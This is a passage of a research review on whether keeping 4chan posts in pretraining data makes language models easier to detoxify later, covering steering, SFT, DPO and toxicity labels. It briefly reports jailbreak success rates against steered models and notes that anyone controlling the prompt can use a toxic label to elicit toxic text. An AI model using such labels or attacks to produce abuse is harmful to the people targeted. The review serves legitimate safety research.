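For the main experiment, Li and colleagues trained versions of OLMo 1B on about 20 billion tokens of C4, which they treated as clean, and added posts from the anonymous forum 4chan. The posts came from a collection covering its "politically incorrect" board, which Jiang and colleagues call notorious for racist, sexist and obscene remarks. The toxic share ranged from 0% to 25% in five-point steps, and the researchers trained two models for each mixture. The amount of C4 stayed the same, so the models with more toxic text also trained on more text overall, up to 25.7 billion tokens.

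The added posts hardly affected general ability. Accuracy on MMLU, where guessing would score 25%, rose from 31.2% with no toxic text to 32.8% with 20% toxic text, then fell to 31.4% with 25%. The average of eight other tests stayed between 51% and 52%. These results fit the appendix, which calls the effect minimal, better than the main text, which suggests that a moderate amount of toxic data can improve general ability. The models became better at recognising toxic text, consistent with Longpre and colleagues' finding that filtering it out made models worse at recognising it.

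The researchers then tested how well toxicity could be detected from the models' internal activations. They used 8,960 sentences from ToxiGen, a machine-written collection of toxic and harmless statements about 13 demographic groups. For each attention head, a component that passes information between words, they trained a probe, a simple classifier that uses only that head's activations to distinguish toxic sentences from harmless ones. Average accuracy was about one percentage point higher in the model trained with 25% toxic text than in the model trained with none (95% interval 0.67 to 1.18). The model trained with toxic text also had more heads whose probes were highly accurate.

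These probes show that toxicity was easier to read from the activations, but they don't measure entanglement. Measuring it would require the directions of all the other features, and nobody has a complete list of a language model's features. Shi and colleagues regard a successful probe as fairly weak evidence about a feature. They consider the evidence stronger when changing the feature also changes the model's behaviour.

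### Steering at the same cost

Activation steering makes such a change while the model generates text, without further training. Li and colleagues chose 30 attention heads and shifted their activations away from toxicity at every step, at one of three strengths. They also tried instructing the model to be respectful and unbiased. They used Perspective API to score the model's continuations from 0 to 100, with 3,000 prompts from each of ToxiGen and RealToxicityPrompts. They measured damage to the model's general ability by its loss on ordinary web text.

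| Treatment | ToxiGen, clean data | ToxiGen, 10% toxic | RealToxicityPrompts, clean data | RealToxicityPrompts, 10% toxic | Loss, clean data | Loss, 10% toxic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Instruction | 32.1 | 29.1 | 31.0 | 24.8 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.3 | 8.2 | 20.4 | 14.3 | 2.72 | 2.85 |
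| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 13.3 | 7.1 | 2.88 | 3.23 |

Without treatment, the model trained with toxic data did clearly worse than the clean model on both tests. With only the instruction, it did better on both, with no increase in loss. With weak steering, it scored as well as or better than the clean model did with medium steering, and its loss was lower.

With heavier steering, the advantage of the model trained with toxic data depends on the test. At the same strength setting, steering raised this model's loss about twice as much as the clean model's, so it is fairer to compare settings with similar loss. With strong steering, the clean model scored 19.8 on ToxiGen and 13.3 on RealToxicityPrompts at a loss of 2.88. With medium steering, the model trained with toxic data scored 8.2 and 14.3 at a loss of 2.85, making it much less toxic on ToxiGen but slightly more toxic on RealToxicityPrompts.

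ToxiGen may favour the model trained with toxic data for two reasons. The steering directions apparently came from probes trained on ToxiGen sentences, and 4chan users attack many of the same groups as those sentences. The lowest toxicity scores in the table also came with a loss of 3.23, which means that perplexity was 84% higher than without steering. Those scores may be low partly because the model's text made less sense.

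The larger rise in loss also fits poorly with the entanglement explanation. If the toxicity direction overlapped less with other features, pushing along it should have raised the loss less. The loss may have risen more because the same setting moved the activations further in the model trained with toxic data, but the published results aren't enough to tell.

The benefit was largest at 10% toxic text. Above that share, the steered models became more toxic again, but they remained less toxic than the steered model pretrained without toxic text. In a test with 200 harmful requests, attacks on strongly steered models succeeded 38.5% of the time with toxic pretraining data and 46% of the time without it. This difference could be due to chance.

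### SFT and DPO

Steering is rare in ordinary post-training, so the SFT and DPO results matter more for estimating the cost of alignment. All models in this table received the same post-training data.

| Toxic share of corpus | ToxiGen after SFT | RealToxicityPrompts after SFT | ToxiGen after DPO | RealToxicityPrompts after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 39.3 | 28.0 | 38.9 | 29.7 |
| 5% | 38.4 | 26.2 | 33.9 | 19.9 |
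| 10% | 37.6 | 25.8 | 27.5 | 13.0 |
| 15% | 37.5 | 25.8 | 26.9 | 13.2 |
| 20% | 38.2 | 26.4 | 29.3 | 16.0 |

After SFT, the model trained with 10% toxic text scored only about two points better than the clean model on the two tests. That is still surprising, because before SFT it had scored 8 points worse on one and 15 points worse on the other. After DPO, its toxicity score on RealToxicityPrompts was less than half the clean model's, and its loss was only 0.02 higher.

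DPO barely improved the clean model, which makes it a weak baseline. The preference pairs came from UltraFeedback, a general dataset in which helpful answers are preferred. Li and colleagues did not try pairs that contrast toxic with non-toxic text, which Lee and colleagues had used successfully on GPT-2. The experiment therefore doesn't show that deliberately removing toxicity would be harder in a model pretrained on a clean corpus.

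Lower toxicity on these tests doesn't mean a model is safer in other ways. DPO with UltraFeedback also made Lu and colleagues' models refuse fewer harmful requests. Perspective would give a low toxicity score to a polite answer that helps with a dangerous request.

This experiment measures two of the four meanings of "harder": the failures that remain after identical post-training and the capability lost during it. It doesn't measure how many preference pairs each model would need to reach the same score, or whether the improvement would survive further training. If further training undid the improvement, the model pretrained with toxic data would revert to the behavior of a more toxic base model.

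### Labels on toxic text

Prabhumoye, Patwary and colleagues (2023), in *Adding Instructions during Pretraining*, tested toxicity labels like those of Korbak and colleagues on larger models, using a corpus of 339 billion tokens, mostly from Common Crawl. They split it into samples of 2,000 tokens and scored each with Perspective. About 4.1% scored 0.5 or more. They then compared three ways of using the scores:

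- The filter replaced the toxic samples with the same number of non-toxic ones.
- A method called MEDA put "toxicity: 0.5" before most toxic samples and "toxicity: 0.1" before half of the samples that scored below 0.1.
- A method called INST used ordinary sentences for the same purpose, such as "This is a non-toxic post."

In tests of the labelled models, each prompt followed the non-toxic label. INST lowered toxicity probability by an average of 61% in models with 357 million and 1.3 billion parameters, compared with 17% for the filter. With 8.3 billion parameters, the reductions were 70% and 20%. Most of INST's advantage disappeared when the prompt had no label, so the developer has to control the start of the model's input. Anyone else who controls it can use the toxic label to get toxic text.

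With the filter, these models' scores on four tests of recognising offensive text rose by 2.5% on average, slightly more than with either kind of label. But when the researchers removed whole toxic documents without replacing them, recognition fell by 8%. The harm from filtering may therefore depend on how developers filter, as well as on how much toxic text remains.

Li and colleagues compared their models with their own versions of MEDA and INST, trained on labelled clean data. On ToxiGen, INST came close to the weakly steered model trained with toxic data (19.0 compared with 16.3), but on RealToxicityPrompts it did not (30.1 compared with 20.1). The comparison probably underestimates how well labels work, partly because C4 contains little toxic text from which a model could learn what the toxic label means. For MEDA, Li and colleagues also describe inserting the exact Perspective score,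 which Prabhumoye and colleagues had found much less effective than using two fixed values (a 7% reduction in toxicity probability compared with 36%). A fairer test would add labels to the mixture with 10% 4chan posts.

Similar labels can also work in fine-tuning. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) describes training a 7-billion-parameter base model on 24,000 persuasive but toxic Reddit replies, with a prompt that asked for a mean or harassing reply. Four of the five prompts led to less harassment than an alternative training method. The model presumably learns to associate the abuse with the request, much as it associates toxic text with a toxic label in pretraining.

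In the most recent work, *Steerable by Design*, Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026) extended labels well beyond toxicity. They pretrained a 3-billion-parameter model with 844 labels for different properties of the upcoming text, which enter through a separate channel that the text cannot change. The model was easier to steer than Pythia 2.8B and about as easy as Qwen2.5 3B, and it resisted attempts to override the steering better than either. They also cite an earlier comparison in which steering vectors performed poorly against simple prompting and fine-tuning, which is a reason not to judge a corpus by steering alone.

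### Would a larger model need the extra toxic text?

A wider model can keep its features further apart. When features far outnumber dimensions, the bound on entanglement is close to 1/√*M*, or about 0.031 with 1,024 dimensions and 0.008 with 16,384. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) describes toy models with little superposition that represent the most frequent features and leave out the rest. A wider model of this kind would also have room for rarer features.

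Larger models may also need fewer examples of each feature. In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) studied factual relations, such as the one between a country and its capital. OLMo 1B reliably formed a linear representation of a relation once its pairs of names had occurred together about 4,000 times on average in the training data. For OLMo 7B, the threshold was only about 1,000. The researchers caution that they tested only three models and only factual relations. If toxicity works the same way, the number of toxic examples matters more than their share of the corpus, and a long training run could supply enough even if they are rare.

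Ordinary pretraining does seem to be enough for steering to work. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, looked for directions that make OLMo 3 7B act out a trait such as "evil", meaning an intent to harm or manipulate people. The "evil" direction was about as effective after roughly 12 billion tokens as it ever became, and directions from early in pretraining still worked on the finished assistant. SFT reduced only impoliteness, and most of the reduction in "evil" came with DPO. Li and colleagues' results show a similar difference between the two methods. But every version of the model came from the same training run, so the study can't show whether more toxic text would have made the traits easier to suppress.

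Results from Rathi and Radford also suggest that scale reduces the need for examples. Probes on models trained without medical tokens were slightly worse at separating medical words from others, and the gap narrowed as the models grew from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. The filtered models were still poor at distinguishing neurology from infectious disease. By analogy, a large model trained on little toxic text might detect that a sentence is unusual but fail to classify it as a threat, a slur or a joke.

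### Evidence for and against keeping toxic text

Tice and colleagues say their findings agree with those of Li and colleagues, but in their own experiments extra examples of misaligned AI helped or hurt depending on when the model saw them. The extra risk in Maini and colleagues' model trained only on safe pages is also consistent with Li and colleagues' findings, but it was small. Neither study repeated the experiment with 4chan posts.

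Other researchers have reduced toxicity by weakening the influence of toxic text during training. *IF-GUIDE* reports that suppressing the effect of the tokens that contribute most to toxic output made models up to three times less toxic than DPO did. *Detoxification for LLM* (2026) rewrites the toxic parts of a corpus while keeping their meaning. This lowered GPT-2 XL's toxicity probability from 0.42 to 0.18, and the paper argues that cleaner text also reduces the cost of later adjustments. The toxicity figures don't measure that cost, and Li and colleagues also found their clean base model less toxic, so the two results don't conflict. Jiang and colleagues rewrote posts from the same 4chan collection, and Perspective rated the results less toxic than ordinary conversations written by the same model. A developer could therefore use the information in such posts without the abuse, but would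 lose the toxic examples that Li and colleagues consider useful.

Li and colleagues' design leaves several simpler explanations open. All their models had about 1 billion parameters, and all the toxic text came from one forum. The researchers added it to a fixed amount of clean text, and did not train a model with the same amount of extra text from a polite forum for comparison. Part of the benefit could therefore come from short, informal posts of any kind, which C4 may lack. Testing several toxic sources and a polite forum would separate these explanations.

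They also didn't test the steered models for bias or factual accuracy. Bias is a particular concern because *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* links toxic sentences to stronger stereotypes in small models. Li and colleagues found that the 50 words closest to the toxicity direction include "Gay" in the clean model, and "Jew" and "Jews" in the model with 4chan posts. Steering away from that direction could make a model avoid mentioning these groups at all, which would lower its toxicity score without making it fairer.

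### What this means for an unfiltered crawl

The best mixture contained about 2 billion tokens of 4chan posts, or 10% of the training text. Mendu and colleagues counted only 0.2% of Common Crawl pages as promoting hate or violence, so the raw crawl would contain a far smaller share of hateful text than this mixture.

If those pages are of average length, a 20-trillion-token sample of the crawl still contains about 40 billion tokens of hateful text, 20 times as much as the best mixture did. If the benefit depends on the total amount of such text, that is more than enough, and a developer could remove a good deal of it without losing the benefit. But the crawl has too little to help much if the benefit depends on the share of the data that is hateful. Li and colleagues varied the amount and the share together, so we can't tell from their results which one matters.

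The best share of toxic text probably varies from case to case. Li and colleagues call 25% deliberately exaggerated and advise developers to find the right amount by experiment. That requires knowing how much toxic text a corpus contains and what kind it is, which a developer who skips filtering altogether hasn't measured. Their results support deliberately keeping some toxic text, preferably labelled, and testing the model both before and after post-training. The experiment didn't include spam or false health advice, so the results are no reason to keep either.
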